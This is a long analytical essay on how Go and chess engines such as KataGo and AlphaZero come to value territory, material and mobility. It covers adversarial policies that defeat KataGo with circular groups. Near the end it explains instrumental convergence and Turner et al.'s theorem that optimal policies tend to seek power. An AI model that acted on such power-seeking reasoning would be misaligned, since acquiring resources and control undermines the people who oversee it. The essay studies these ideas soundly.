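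*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026), a study of human and engine play, uses this ownership output to measure territorial control. The study also includes a check against Leela Zero, an open-source engine without an ownership output, which plays out 200 games from a position. The check then averages who owns each point at the end. If Black owned a point in 150 of the games and White in 50, its value would be (150 − 50)/200 = +0.5. Because this map of territory comes from finished games, an engine trained only on results can produce one through its play even if its network doesn't contain one.

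### How the score affects KataGo's moves

Unlike the ownership output, the predicted score does enter KataGo's search. For a final lead of x points, Wu adds together two quantities:

u_win = +1 for a win, −1 for a loss

u_score = c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀)/b)

Here b is the width of the board and x₀ is the score that the network predicts when the search begins. Wu set c to 0.5 for the first two days of KataGo's main training run and to 0.4 after that. With c = 0.4 on a 19-by-19 board, finishing 10 points better than predicted adds 0.12. Turning a certain loss into a certain win adds 2, so KataGo would give up about 6 percentage points of its chance of winning to gain those 10 points. This estimate treats the final score as known, but the search averages over the network's uncertainty about it.

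The curve flattens as the gain increases. Finishing 100 points better than predicted adds 0.35, less than three times what finishing 10 points better adds, so an unlikely but enormous gain has little effect on the program's choice of move. The score term also stays between −0.4 and +0.4, so a certain win is always valued above a certain loss.

Wu added the score term to KataGo's objective to make the engine more useful for analysing human games and for playing with a handicap. The term gives extra territory some value even when the win is secure. So if KataGo collects points it doesn't need, we can't infer that self-play taught it to value territory for its own sake.

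The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone handicap. Shin began the deciding game with an estimated lead of 18.5 points and won by 11.5, so KataGo recovered seven points in a game it was almost certain to lose. Shin said afterwards that KataGo doesn't take desperate risks even when behind. Both facts fit a program that plays for the score as well as the result, and they contrast with AlphaGo's play in its loss to Lee. But the two programs also differ in strength and many other ways, so the score term may not be the main reason for the contrast.

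### Probing for the words Go players use

Stockfish's formula gave researchers a list of concepts to look for in chess networks. Go had no such list for vague ideas like influence, so *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (Tomlin, He and Klein, 2022) used comments written by human reviewers. The researchers collected 9,524 full-size games from the Go Teaching Ladder, a service where stronger players reviewed weaker players' games. The games had 458,182 comments, with a median length of 14 words.

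Tomlin and colleagues trained linear probes to predict from a network's activations whether the comment on a position contained a given word. They trained probes for 30 Go terms and 60 ordinary words on each of two networks. One network had learned to imitate moves from 228,000 games and played at a good amateur level. The other, from Facebook's AlphaZero reproduction ELF OpenGo, had learned from self-play and was not trained to predict ownership or score.

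They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). Take one position whose comment contains the word and one whose comment doesn't. The AUC is the probability that the probe gives the first a higher score, so guessing produces 0.5 and a perfect probe 1. These are the results for the terms closest to territory, influence and safety, using the best layer for each:

| Term | Meaning | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
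|---|---|---|---|
| Moyo | A side's sphere of influence | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Influence | Long-range effect of stones | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Thickness | Strength of a group | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Atari | Threat to capture on the next move | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Eye | Surrounded empty space | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Alive | Safe from capture | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Territory | Controlled empty space | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Life | Inability to be captured | 0.62 | 0.63 |

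All the values are above chance, but most are modest. Across the 30 terms, the probes predicted Go terms significantly better than ordinary words, and they did significantly better on the trained imitation network than on an untrained one. Tomlin and colleagues also used fixed rules to find cuts, eyes, ladders and walls on the board. Probes for these patterns averaged 0.96 and 0.98 on the two networks, compared with 0.68 and 0.70 for the Go terms. The patterns were easiest to detect in early layers and the terms in later ones, which suggests that the terms relate to more abstract information.

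These results don't establish that the networks represent influence better than territory. Reviewers mention territory when they have something to explain about it, and every game has territory that no comment mentions. "Influence" and "moyo" may also be easier to predict because reviewers use them mostly while much of the board is empty, so a probe could do fairly well by detecting the stage of the game. The term for the opening, "fuseki", had values of 0.85 and 0.84. One of the ordinary words, "opponents", reached 0.85 and 0.89, higher than any term in the table. Tomlin and colleagues suggest that such words are associated with particular Go concepts.

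The results for the two networks were also very similar, with a correlation of 0.97 across words, even though ELF OpenGo is far stronger. What the probes detected therefore had little to do with the difference in strength. Tomlin and colleagues do not claim that either network uses this information to choose moves.

*Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) describes a more recent dataset that could address the problem with comments. It pairs comments from the same archive with KataGo's estimates of the winning chance, the score and the ownership of each point for about 69,000 positions, so researchers could separate positions with unsettled territory from those where a reviewer happened to mention it. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) tests a language model that recommends and explains Go moves, and warns that a model may not apply a concept appropriately even if a probe can decode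 it. Earlier research had found that such models can recommend a good move but misuse Go terms when explaining it.

### Large circular groups

The clearest evidence about how Go networks judge safety comes from positions they misjudge. Wang and colleagues trained an opponent, called an adversary, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves in these games, and its search could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

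The first adversary exploited how KataGo counted territory. It left stray stones in areas that KataGo controlled, and KataGo passed without capturing them. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, an empty area that touches both colours counts for nobody, so the adversary won with the one small corner it held. The adversary won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues stopped this by forbidding KataGo to pass until passing could no longer change the result, and then trained another adversary.

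The second adversary induced KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group, then surrounded and captured it. It won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 simulations per move, more than KataGo needs to beat the best human players. KataGo typically predicted its own victory with over 99 per cent confidence for most of the game, and often changed its estimate only one move before it lost the ring. The adversary is otherwise weak and loses to human amateurs.

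More search helped only partly. KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games with ten million simulations per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer. The network guides the search, so if it rates the ring as safe, it can steer the search away from the moves that endanger the ring.

Ownership training can't be the whole explanation, because engines without it have the same weakness. The adversary won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo without training against either. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method from the adversary's games and used it to win more than 90 per cent of games against a KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving the program a nine-stone handicap. Wu, posting as lightvector in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, recalls that he had already found the problem in several engines in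 about 2020 or 2021.

Wu suspects that the networks learn to judge a group's strength with a shortcut: following its stones in every direction and adding up the eyes and liberties. In an ordinary group every path ends, but in a ring-shaped group the paths lead back to the start, and the network may count the same liberties again. Suppose a ring with six liberties is in a capturing race with a surrounding group that has eight. The ring will normally run out of liberties first and be captured. If the network counts the ring's liberties twice, it gets 12 and predicts that the ring will win.

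Wang and colleagues looked for signs of the error inside KataGo by comparing two positions that differed only by one stone, which broke the ring. The activations were similar at layer 25 but differed strongly in a few channels at layer 26. A version of KataGo trained on such positions differed from the original in the same channels. This suggests where the judgement goes wrong, but the researchers didn't test Wu's explanation directly by altering those channels to see whether KataGo's evaluation changed.

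### What retraining achieved

From December 2022, KataGo's training included some games that started from positions with circular groups, at first 0.08 per cent of the total and later a few tenths of a per cent. The retrained versions defended well against the original adversary. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained new adversaries against these versions to test whether KataGo had learned to judge circular groups in general.

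They also tried two other defences. In one, they alternated between training an adversary and retraining KataGo against it, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points at each layer, with a transformer, in case the convolutional design was responsible for the shortcut. Adversaries that used circular groups still beat every version:

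| Version | Simulations per move | Games lost to a newly trained adversary (%) |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56 |
| After nine rounds of retraining | 65,536 | 42 |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78 |

After the nine rounds, KataGo usually beat each earlier adversary in the series, as long as it could search a little. A new adversary, trained with less than 5 per cent of the computing power used for the defended version, still won 81 per cent of games when KataGo ran 512 simulations per move. The adversary won only 4 per cent when KataGo ran 4,096, so retraining had made the weakness harder to exploit. The adversaries mainly varied the size of the ring and the stones inside it. Human players find these variations about equally easy to handle, but KataGo did not reliably apply what it had learned about one to the next.

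The transformer's losses suggest that the convolutional design isn't the main cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the most likely remaining explanation, because an engine that plays only against itself may never explore certain positions. KataGo's developer also points to self-play in the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research, explaining that fights between large groups take a huge number of forms. Self-play covers the ordinary ones fairly well but rarely produces circular groups, and too little of what the network learns from ordinary fights applies to them.

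Tseng and colleagues also found a failure that did not involve a ring. One adversary won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo, at 512 simulations per move, by getting it to give away two stones. KataGo's network predicted that it would recapture, but a rule against repeating a position made the recapture illegal, and one of the adversary's dead groups came back to life. The network's input shows which moves this rule forbids, but KataGo's developer found that its predictions in these positions stayed the same whichever version of the rule was in force. He suggests that the network had overgeneralised, because the same shape is usually harmless and the rule almost never matters.

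The latest KataGo version that Tseng and colleagues tested dates from May 2024. Training has continued since then, so their figures may not apply to the current network. Shin's victory in 2026 doesn't settle the question either, since he had a handicap in the deciding game and won it by concentrating on territory.

These failures show that a network can predict safety very well in ordinary games without computing whether the opponent can capture a group. In self-play, large groups with many liberties nearly always survive, so a network that treats such groups as safe rarely makes an error that training could correct. If researchers trained and tested a probe for safety only on ordinary games, it could be highly accurate whether the network had worked out which groups were safe or had only learned what safe groups usually look like.

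## Whether these are compiled judgements of usefulness

If AlphaZero's value head gives a position a higher score because one side has an extra rook, one explanation is that the network contains a compiled valuation. This means it has learned that rooks are useful for winning and applies that judgement without calculating what the rook will do. The term comes from programming, where a compiler translates a program once in advance so that the computer doesn't have to interpret it every time it runs.

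This explanation depends on four premises:

1. Training rewards only the result of the game.
2. The feature, such as an extra rook or greater mobility, affects the network's evaluation.
3. It does so because it helps to win, by widening the player's choices or narrowing the opponent's.
4. The network applies the judgement without working this out afresh in each position.

Each premise rules out an alternative explanation. If people had supplied the piece values, the judgement would be theirs. If the value head didn't use mobility, the network would have information about mobility but no valuation of it. Mobility might also raise the score only because it accompanies something else that wins games, such as an attack on the king. And if the network calculated what the rook could do in every new position, a stored judgement would be unnecessary. Which premises hold can differ between engines,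 and between material, mobility and space.

### Training on results alone

AlphaZero meets the condition about rewards almost exactly. Game results train its value head directly and its policy head indirectly, because the policy head learns to imitate a search that relies on the value head's estimates. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, a preprint on AlphaZero's chess concepts, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) note that the training formula has no penalty for winning slowly. They found that AlphaZero sometimes chose a slow strategic win where grandmasters preferred to simplify and finish the game.

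Several other engines don't meet the condition. Stockfish's network first learned from scores computed from hand-written terms, and KataGo's network also learns to predict territory and the final score. If these networks favour material or territory, the preference may come partly from their designers.

### Whether the features affect the evaluation

The evidence that engines value material because it is useful for winning is fairly good. Piece counts predict AlphaZero's evaluation well, and Stockfish played worse after training without positions in which only one side had a queen. For mobility and space, the evidence is mostly correlational, a limit that McGrath and colleagues acknowledge for concept-based methods in general. Two experiments in Schut and colleagues' preprint add a little support.

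One study examined the value head, which reduces the trunk's 16,384 activations to 64 numbers before estimating the result. For each concept, it searched for a direction in these 64 numbers along which positions with the concept score higher than positions without it. On new positions, this order held 98 per cent of the time for concepts about particular pieces and 75 per cent for Stockfish's concepts, compared with about half for guessing. Since the value head only has to predict the result, information it retains is more likely to be used than information in the trunk. But most of Stockfish's terms correlate with winning, so a direction that only tracked who was winning would also beat guessing.

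In the other experiment, Schut and colleagues changed AlphaZero's activations z to strengthen a concept with direction v:

z̃ = (1 − α)z + αβ(‖z‖/‖v‖)v

They tested this on strategic puzzles grouped by theme, with 100 positions per theme. The change made AlphaZero's policy solve more of the puzzles that matched the concept, and the gain was largest for the concepts whose directions had done best on new positions. This suggests that the policy can use such information.

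However, the best value of β was 0.01. With α = 0.1, the change shrinks the original activations by 10 per cent and adds a vector only a thousandth of their original length, so some of the effect may come from the shrinking. The experiment also measured only the choice of move, so it doesn't show that mobility or space raises the value head's score.

### How search results enter a network

Search works out the consequences of a move, and training teaches the network the conclusion. Suppose AlphaZero's policy head gives one move a probability of 60 per cent and another 10 per cent, but the search finds a strong reply to the first move and spends 70 per cent of its visits on the second. Training then pushes the second move's probability towards 70 per cent. When a similar position arises, the network can suggest the second move immediately, although it has not been trained to reproduce the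 reply that refuted the first.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how far this can go. "Amortized" means that the slow calculation is done once, during training, and the network then reuses the results. They took 10 million human games from the chess site Lichess, containing about 530 million different positions. Stockfish 16 scored every legal move in each position, spending 50 milliseconds on each move. The resulting 15.3 billion scores would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 8,864 days to produce.

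Stockfish gives its scores in hundredths of a pawn, c, which the researchers converted to a percentage chance of winning:

W = 100/(1 + e^(−0.00368c))

A score of one pawn becomes a 59 per cent chance of winning, and five pawns becomes 86 per cent. The researchers divided the range from 0 to 100 into 128 equal bins and trained a transformer to predict which bin each move's winning chance fell into. The largest version had 16 layers and 270 million parameters. The model estimates the winning chance for each legal move separately and plays the move with the highest expected value, without building a tree of replies.

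Playing fast games on Lichess, this transformer reached a rating of 2895 against humans, which is grandmaster level. The researchers also ran a tournament between engines, with ratings that aren't comparable to those against humans:

| Engine | Tree search | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | No | 2299 | 95.4 |
| AlphaZero, policy head only | No | 1777 | 56.1 |
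| AlphaZero, value head only | No | 1992 | 82.0 |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2470 | 95.6 |
| Leela Chess Zero, value head only | No | 2418 | 95.9 |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2858 | 99.6 |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8 |

Memorised positions can't explain these results, since only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions were in the training data. The transformer must have learned something that applies across positions. But search still helps. In the table, AlphaZero with search scored 478 points higher than its value head alone, and the transformer remained about 400 points behind the version of Stockfish it learned from.

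The transformer's rating against humans also calls for some caution, because its rating against other programs on Lichess was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the ratings differ because humans resign lost positions while programs play on, because programs punish the transformer's occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and because the two groups of players may have incompatible ratings.

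The transformer learned which positions were winning, but not always how to win them. Stockfish's scores for forced mates all became 100 per cent, so the transformer couldn't tell a mate in three from a mate in five. It could switch between winning plans without completing any of them, and sometimes drew or lost. The researchers got round this by letting Stockfish choose the move when the top five moves all had predicted scores above 99 per cent and Stockfish agreed.

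Later work has improved on the method. *Stop Regressing* (2024) changed how training penalises errors and reports that this closed the puzzle-solving gap with AlphaZero using 400 simulations. Ruoss and colleagues adopted the change for the results above. They also report that the Leela networks described in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) play better at a similar size with less computation. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) uses a similar transformer trained on Stockfish 17.

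These transformers are evidence that a network can store much of what search finds. But they learned from Stockfish's scores rather than from the results of games, so they are poor evidence about where a preference for material comes from.

### Look-ahead inside the network

A network that plays without tree search could still look ahead by using its many layers to work through a few moves. Ruoss and colleagues found that deeper networks generally played better than shallow ones with the same number of parameters. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7 per cent with two layers and 81.3 per cent with 16, though it didn't improve further with 32. We would expect this if the layers carried out a calculation in steps, but depth could help in other ways.

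Jenner and colleagues provide more direct evidence by showing that Leela's choice of move in some puzzles depends on look-ahead. They also found components that pass information along the squares a piece could move to: 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks, out of 360 in the network. For example, when the player's second move was a rook move, they tested whether the rook components helped the network assess the rook's effects from its new square. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and about more than one line of play.

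So the fourth premise is false for at least some sharp positions, where the network computes what particular pieces will do. But Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles where look-ahead was likely, keeping only about 22,500 of 900,000. They don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and Cruz found that its look-ahead varied greatly between positions. A stored judgement is more plausible in a quiet position, where an extra pawn or more space may not matter for another 30 moves.

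The network has to calculate how much mobility a side has in each new position, because the pieces stand on different squares, but it doesn't have to work out again why mobility is useful. The components for rook and knight moves could supply the amount of mobility, while the value head gives it the same weight in every position. For the valuation to be compiled, only that weight has to be stored.

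### When the means and the end separate

Several kinds of preference could make an engine protect its queen. If it valued the queen as an end in itself, it would keep the queen even when it could see that giving it up would win. If it valued the queen as a compiled judgement of usefulness, it would usually keep it but give it up given enough evidence that this would help. If protecting the queen were a habit, the engine would keep doing it where it no longer helped, even if it had the information to recognise this. These preferences lead to different play only in positions where keeping the queen and winning require different moves.

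#### Sacrifices

One of Schut and colleagues' examples comes from an opening in which most players would develop White's bishop to e3. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, which provokes Black into moving a pawn from h7 to h6, and then retreats it to e3. In one line that follows, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which are worth three points less on the textbook scale. White stands better after this sacrifice because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable, but would lose if the pawn were still on h7. The material is the same in both cases, so AlphaZero can't be choosing the sacrifice by counting material.

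This is good evidence that the whole engine doesn't treat a queen as a final value, but weaker evidence about the network alone, because the search helped find the line.

A clearer case of something like a habit comes from Sandmann and colleagues' forgotten puzzles, in which Leela's last layers dropped a correct solution, usually one with a sacrifice. In 97.0 per cent of these puzzles, the value head gave the solving side a better chance of winning after the correct move than after the move that the policy head preferred. The network's own evaluations therefore favoured the correct move, although the value head had the easier task of judging positions after the moves had been played. The policy head's preference for safety was still strong enough to persist where it led to the wrong move.

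McGrath and colleagues found an opening preference in AlphaZero that usefulness doesn't explain. In the Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest chess openings, many experts consider two of Black's third moves equally good. Two of four AlphaZero training runs gave one of these moves a probability of about 90 per cent, and the other two favoured the alternative about as strongly. Search may have amplified a small early difference, because it visits moves that the policy head already favours. The piece values, by contrast, came out close to the conventional ones across three training runs. An accident of training could explain the opening preference, but it is unlikely to produce such similar piece values each time.

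#### Zugzwang

Chess players can't pass, so a player can be in zugzwang, where every legal move makes their position worse. Suppose White has a king on d6 and a pawn on e6, and Black has only a king on d8. If Black is to move, White wins, because Black's king can go only to c8 or e8, and either way White advances the pawn and soon promotes it. If White is to move, the game is a draw with best play.

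Neither material nor mobility distinguishes the two cases. White is a pawn ahead in both, and would have five legal moves to Black's two. Shannon's formula gives White +0.8 whoever is to move: one point for the pawn, minus 0.5 because it is isolated, plus 0.3 for mobility. If White is to move and advances the pawn with check, Black's king goes to e8. White can then protect the pawn by moving the king to e6, but this leaves Black with no legal moves, so the game is drawn by stalemate.

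Extra choices can't hurt a perfect player who is free to ignore them. Zugzwang, where every legal move worsens a player's position, is possible because chess doesn't allow passing. A network that had learned only that restricting the opponent is good would misjudge this kind of position. AlphaZero's network could learn the exception because its input includes the side to move, but it would need enough such positions in training.

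#### Endgame databases

For positions with only a few pieces, programmers have built databases that give the result of perfect play. They work backwards from checkmates and other finished positions, marking every position from which a player can force a win. A database might show that one king move wins and all the others draw, even though no general principle seems to favour that move. The move is best only because of the exact sequence that follows, which may be dozens of moves long.

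A database stores a separate result for every position, so it neither contains nor needs judgements about material or mobility. AlphaZero's network can't store every position in full chess. According to Ruoss and colleagues, it has 27.6 million parameters, far fewer than the number of positions it trained on. It has to rely on features that many positions share, so we should expect something like piece values in the network but not in the database.

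The databases also show where those features mislead. White's king and two knights can't force checkmate against a lone king, so a six-point advantage is only enough for a draw. Adding a black pawn gives Black more material and more mobility, but it can sometimes let White win. The pawn gives Black a legal move in positions that would otherwise be stalemate, which lets White complete the checkmate.

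Researchers could test a network on such endings by taking drawn positions with level material and measuring whether the value head's score rises with mobility. A rise wouldn't necessarily be an error, because the value head predicts the results of imperfect play, in which the more mobile side may win more often. But a network that still gave two knights a large advantage over a lone king would be applying a judgement about material where it isn't useful.

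### Concepts from AlphaZero's plans

The probes in earlier studies looked for concepts that people had already defined. Schut and colleagues instead looked for concepts in AlphaZero's plans. For each position, they compared the line that its search preferred with a worse line that it had also examined. They then searched for a direction v that satisfied

v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's activations in the better and the worse line. Where a plan seemed to avoid something, they reversed the inequality. Among the directions that met the conditions, they chose one with small and mostly zero weights.

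Most of these directions were of little use, so the researchers filtered them. They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept. They kept the concept only if the earlier version didn't already choose the right moves and learned from the training to choose them in new positions. This removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. They then discarded 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts because activations from human games explained them just as well as activations from AlphaZero's games.

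Four grandmasters then tried to learn some of the concepts: Vladimir Kramnik, Gukesh Dommaraju, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. They solved a first set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and then solved a new set. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, gives the scores without saying which player was which:

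| Grandmaster | Before studying AlphaZero's lines | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they improved from 25 to 47 per cent. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error seems too small, because with eight rises and two falls producing a net gain of 11 puzzles, it can't be much below 0.3. A standard error of that size would make the improvement far less certain, though still unlikely to be chance.

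Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, and seeing AlphaZero's lines may simply have encouraged the players to look for strange moves. The study also lacked a comparison group that worked on unrelated positions. The results suggest that people can learn from AlphaZero's plans, but they give little evidence about why AlphaZero chose them.

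In one of the individual positions, White is a pawn down, and AlphaZero advances its kingside pawns instead of trying to win the pawn back. In another, it again chooses to gain space rather than recapture material. A grandmaster found the right move in the first position but not in the second, which came after the study phase. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero gives less weight to material than human players do, and more to space and piece activity.

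This needn't conflict with McGrath and colleagues' finding that material predicts AlphaZero's evaluation much better than space does. They used a broad sample of human games, in which large differences in material usually decide the result. Schut and colleagues selected positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, which leaves out most easy decisions about material. Their conclusion also rests on a few examples and on comparisons with what people would play.

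They describe winning as AlphaZero's terminal goal, and capturing a piece or increasing control of the board as instrumental goals that contribute to it. This matches the idea of a compiled valuation, but they assume it rather than show it. They start from the assumption that a concept motivates each plan, then look for a direction that fits. A direction could separate good lines from bad ones without being the reason for AlphaZero's choice.

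### Prediction and preference

One could object that the value head predicts results without preferring any of them. Training penalises it equally for predicting too high or too low. It also evaluates positions for whichever player is to move, so it predicts that greater mobility helps the opponent as well as the engine.

This is correct for the value head alone. But AlphaZero's search gives more weight to moves with high predicted results, so a feature that raises the prediction also makes the engine more likely to choose moves that produce that feature. Ruoss and colleagues' transformer has a simpler version of this division. Its network predicts a winning chance for each move, and a separate rule selects the move with the highest chance. If the rule selected the lowest instead, the same predictions would make the program give its pieces away, so the preference belongs to the network and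 the rule together.

The policy head is harder to classify. It learns to predict what the search will choose, but when the engine plays without search, this prediction is also its choice of move. Sandmann and colleagues' puzzles show that this choice can differ from the move favoured by the value head's predictions. The safest description is therefore that the value head contains a judgement about what helps to win, and that the engine turns this judgement into a preference by using it to choose moves. Both can be true without the engine wanting anything in the way a person does.

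### Causes, symptoms and threats

Mobility might also be a symptom of an advantage, as Turing suspected, rather than something that helps to win. A value head trained on results would learn to use a symptom as readily as a cause. Self-play gives some protection against this, because the engine then plays for the features it scores highly, which tests whether they help it win.

Suppose 80 per cent of positions with high mobility include a real attack and score 75 per cent on average, while the rest score 50 per cent. The overall average is 70 per cent. If the engine starts to pursue mobility for its own sake, the share with a real attack might fall to 40 per cent, and the average score would drop to 60 per cent. The next round of training would lower the network's estimate. Statistics from masters' games can't be corrected in this way, because the masters don't change their play in response.

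The correction works only for positions the engine reaches, which is why KataGo could keep misjudging circular groups. The correction also can't distinguish a cause from a symptom that is hard to produce without the real advantage. Beal and Smith's matches against weak opponents remain the better evidence that pursuing mobility helps a program win.

Material raises a different difficulty, because a rook may help to win by threatening checkmate or attacking a pawn rather than by giving its owner more choices. One reply is that threats work by narrowing the opponent's choices, as the threat of checkmate limited Black's knight in the example endgame for Shannon's formula. But if we count only moves that don't lose, every winning advantage narrows the opponent's choices by definition, because a player in a lost position has no such moves. The third premise would then be true of any feature that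 helps to win.

The premise is meaningful only with a measure of choice that doesn't depend on the result, such as the number of legal moves or safe squares. By that measure, the premise is at best partly true of material. For instance, Smith's program learned different values for rooks on squares where they have the same mobility.

Trapped pieces would make a useful test, because a trapped rook still counts as five points of material but has almost no moves. A fortress, a defensive position that the opponent can't break down even with extra material, would be a similar test. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* includes one example position for detecting each. A larger study could remove a free rook from some positions and a trapped rook from others, and compare how far the value head's score falls. A much smaller fall for the trapped rook would show that the network isn't just counting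 pieces. A trapped rook can't threaten much either, so the study would also need rooks that have plenty of moves but nothing to attack.

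## Whether the same things are valued under other goals and rules

A value head trained on the results of chess games can learn that rooks help to win at chess, but that is only one goal. Money gives people power because it helps with many goals, including ones they don't have yet. AI safety researchers use the term instrumental convergence for the claim that the same means, such as resources and control, are useful for many different final goals. To tell whether material, mobility and space are useful in this broader way, we have to change the goal or the rules and see whether they still help.

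### Power as an average over goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and give a formula for it. Their theory has a single agent, which moves between a finite number of states by choosing actions. A goal is a reward function R, which assigns a number to each state. The agent maximises the sum of the rewards it collects, and a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times its value, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1. V*_R(s, γ) is the highest total the agent can expect if it starts in state s. The power of s is then

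POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

where E is the average over reward functions drawn at random from a distribution D. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts. The factor in front scales a long sum of rewards back to the size of a single reward.

Suppose s leads only to an end state, where the agent stays forever and collects the reward r at every step. The rewards after s add up to γr + γ²r + … = γr/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives r. If D draws each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, r is 1/2 on average, so s has a POWER of 1/2. If the agent can choose among three end states from s, it goes to the one with the highest reward, which is 3/4 on average, so s has a POWER of 3/4. Beal and Smith used the same average, which is n/(n + 1) for the highest of n numbers, to explain why their program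 with random scores tended towards positions with many moves.

### One ending or three

Suppose the agent is at a fork, where going left leads to one end state and going right leads to three. If γ is close to 1, only the reward of the end state matters. Each of the four end states is equally likely to have the highest reward, and three of them are on the right, so going right is better with probability 3/4.

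The rewards don't have to be random. Any four different rewards, such as 8, 5, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. The largest is on the right in 18 of these, so going right is better in three quarters of them. Turner and colleagues make this kind of comparison in their main theorem. They consider every way of shuffling any reward function's rewards among the states, and show that under certain conditions one action is optimal for at least as many of the shuffled versions as another.

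The proof pairs each goal that favours left with one that favours right. A goal favours left only if the left end state has the highest reward, so swapping that reward with the reward of one end state on the right produces a goal that favours right. Goals that give the highest reward to either of the other two end states on the right also favour right, and they have no partner that favours left.

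This argument needs a symmetry in the environment. The main theorem covers agents that maximise their average reward over the long run, for which only the states or cycles they end up in matter. It requires the endings on the right to include a copy of the endings on the left, identical except for the states involved. Any other endings available from the fork must not share states with either group. For right to have an advantage rather than a possible tie, it must also offer an ending outside the copy that is best for some reward function. A related result covers every discount rate, but it requires the whole set of possible futures after each action to match in this way, which is much harder to satisfy.

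The theorem gives equal weight to every shuffled version of a goal. This is reasonable if we know nothing about the goal, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge that AI designers usually try to specify a good goal.

More POWER also doesn't guarantee that an action is the better choice for most goals. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves this with an example in which one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 but is optimal with probability 1/3, while the other leads to a POWER of 2/3 and is optimal with probability 2/3. These numbers can arise when a long route leads to three end states and a shortcut leads to only two of them. The long route leaves more options open, but it is worth taking only if the end state the shortcut can't reach is the best.

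### Adding an opponent

Turner and colleagues' agent has no opponent, but extra end states give power only to the player who chooses among them. If an opponent chose among the three end states on the right, they would pick the one with the lowest reward for the agent. Going right would then be better only if the reward on the left was the lowest of all four, so the probability that going right is better would fall from 3/4 to 1/4.

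*Minimax functions on Galton-Watson trees* (2018) studies games in which the end positions have random values and the players take turns, one choosing the highest value and the other the lowest. A chess program that searches with random scores makes the same alternating choices over a few moves, which is why Levene and Fenner's theorem counts the opponent's replies as well as the program's own options. POWER, by contrast, measures only what the agent can achieve. Turner and colleagues leave open when, or whether, an agent that seeks POWER would tend to take it from others.

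We can still apply POWER to chess by fixing the opponent's replies in advance and treating them as part of the environment. Suppose each goal gives an independent random reward to every final position, and White can either checkmate immediately or play other moves that could lead to 1,000 different final positions. Checkmate is then the best choice for only one goal in 1,001, although no move is better in ordinary chess. Most of these random goals reward continuing the game, while the real goal of chess is to end it in a particular way.

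Apart from promotion, nothing brings a captured piece back, so every capture rules out many final positions, whichever side loses the piece. Chess players, by contrast, want to take the opponent's pieces and keep their own. An extra rook may well increase what a player can achieve, but the number of possible final positions doesn't show this by itself.

### Empowerment and mobility

Empowerment, a measure that Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005, makes no use of goals. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, explain it as the most information that an agent's actions can carry into what the agent senses later:

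𝔈 = max I(A; S) = max [H(S) − H(S|A)]

Here A is the action, S is the later state, and H measures uncertainty in bits. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions at random. If every action has only one possible result, H(S|A) is zero, and empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach.

No two legal moves in a chess position have the same result, so one-step empowerment in chess is always the logarithm of the number of legal moves. White has 20 possible first moves, for example, which gives an empowerment of log₂ 20, or about 4.32 bits. Shannon and Slater used the number of legal moves itself as their measure of mobility. Because of the logarithm, an extra move adds more empowerment when there are few moves. Going from one move to two adds one bit, while going from 20 to 30 adds 0.58.

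One part of Papa's evaluation function compared the number of moves available to each side on a logarithmic scale, so that part equals the program's one-step empowerment minus its opponent's.

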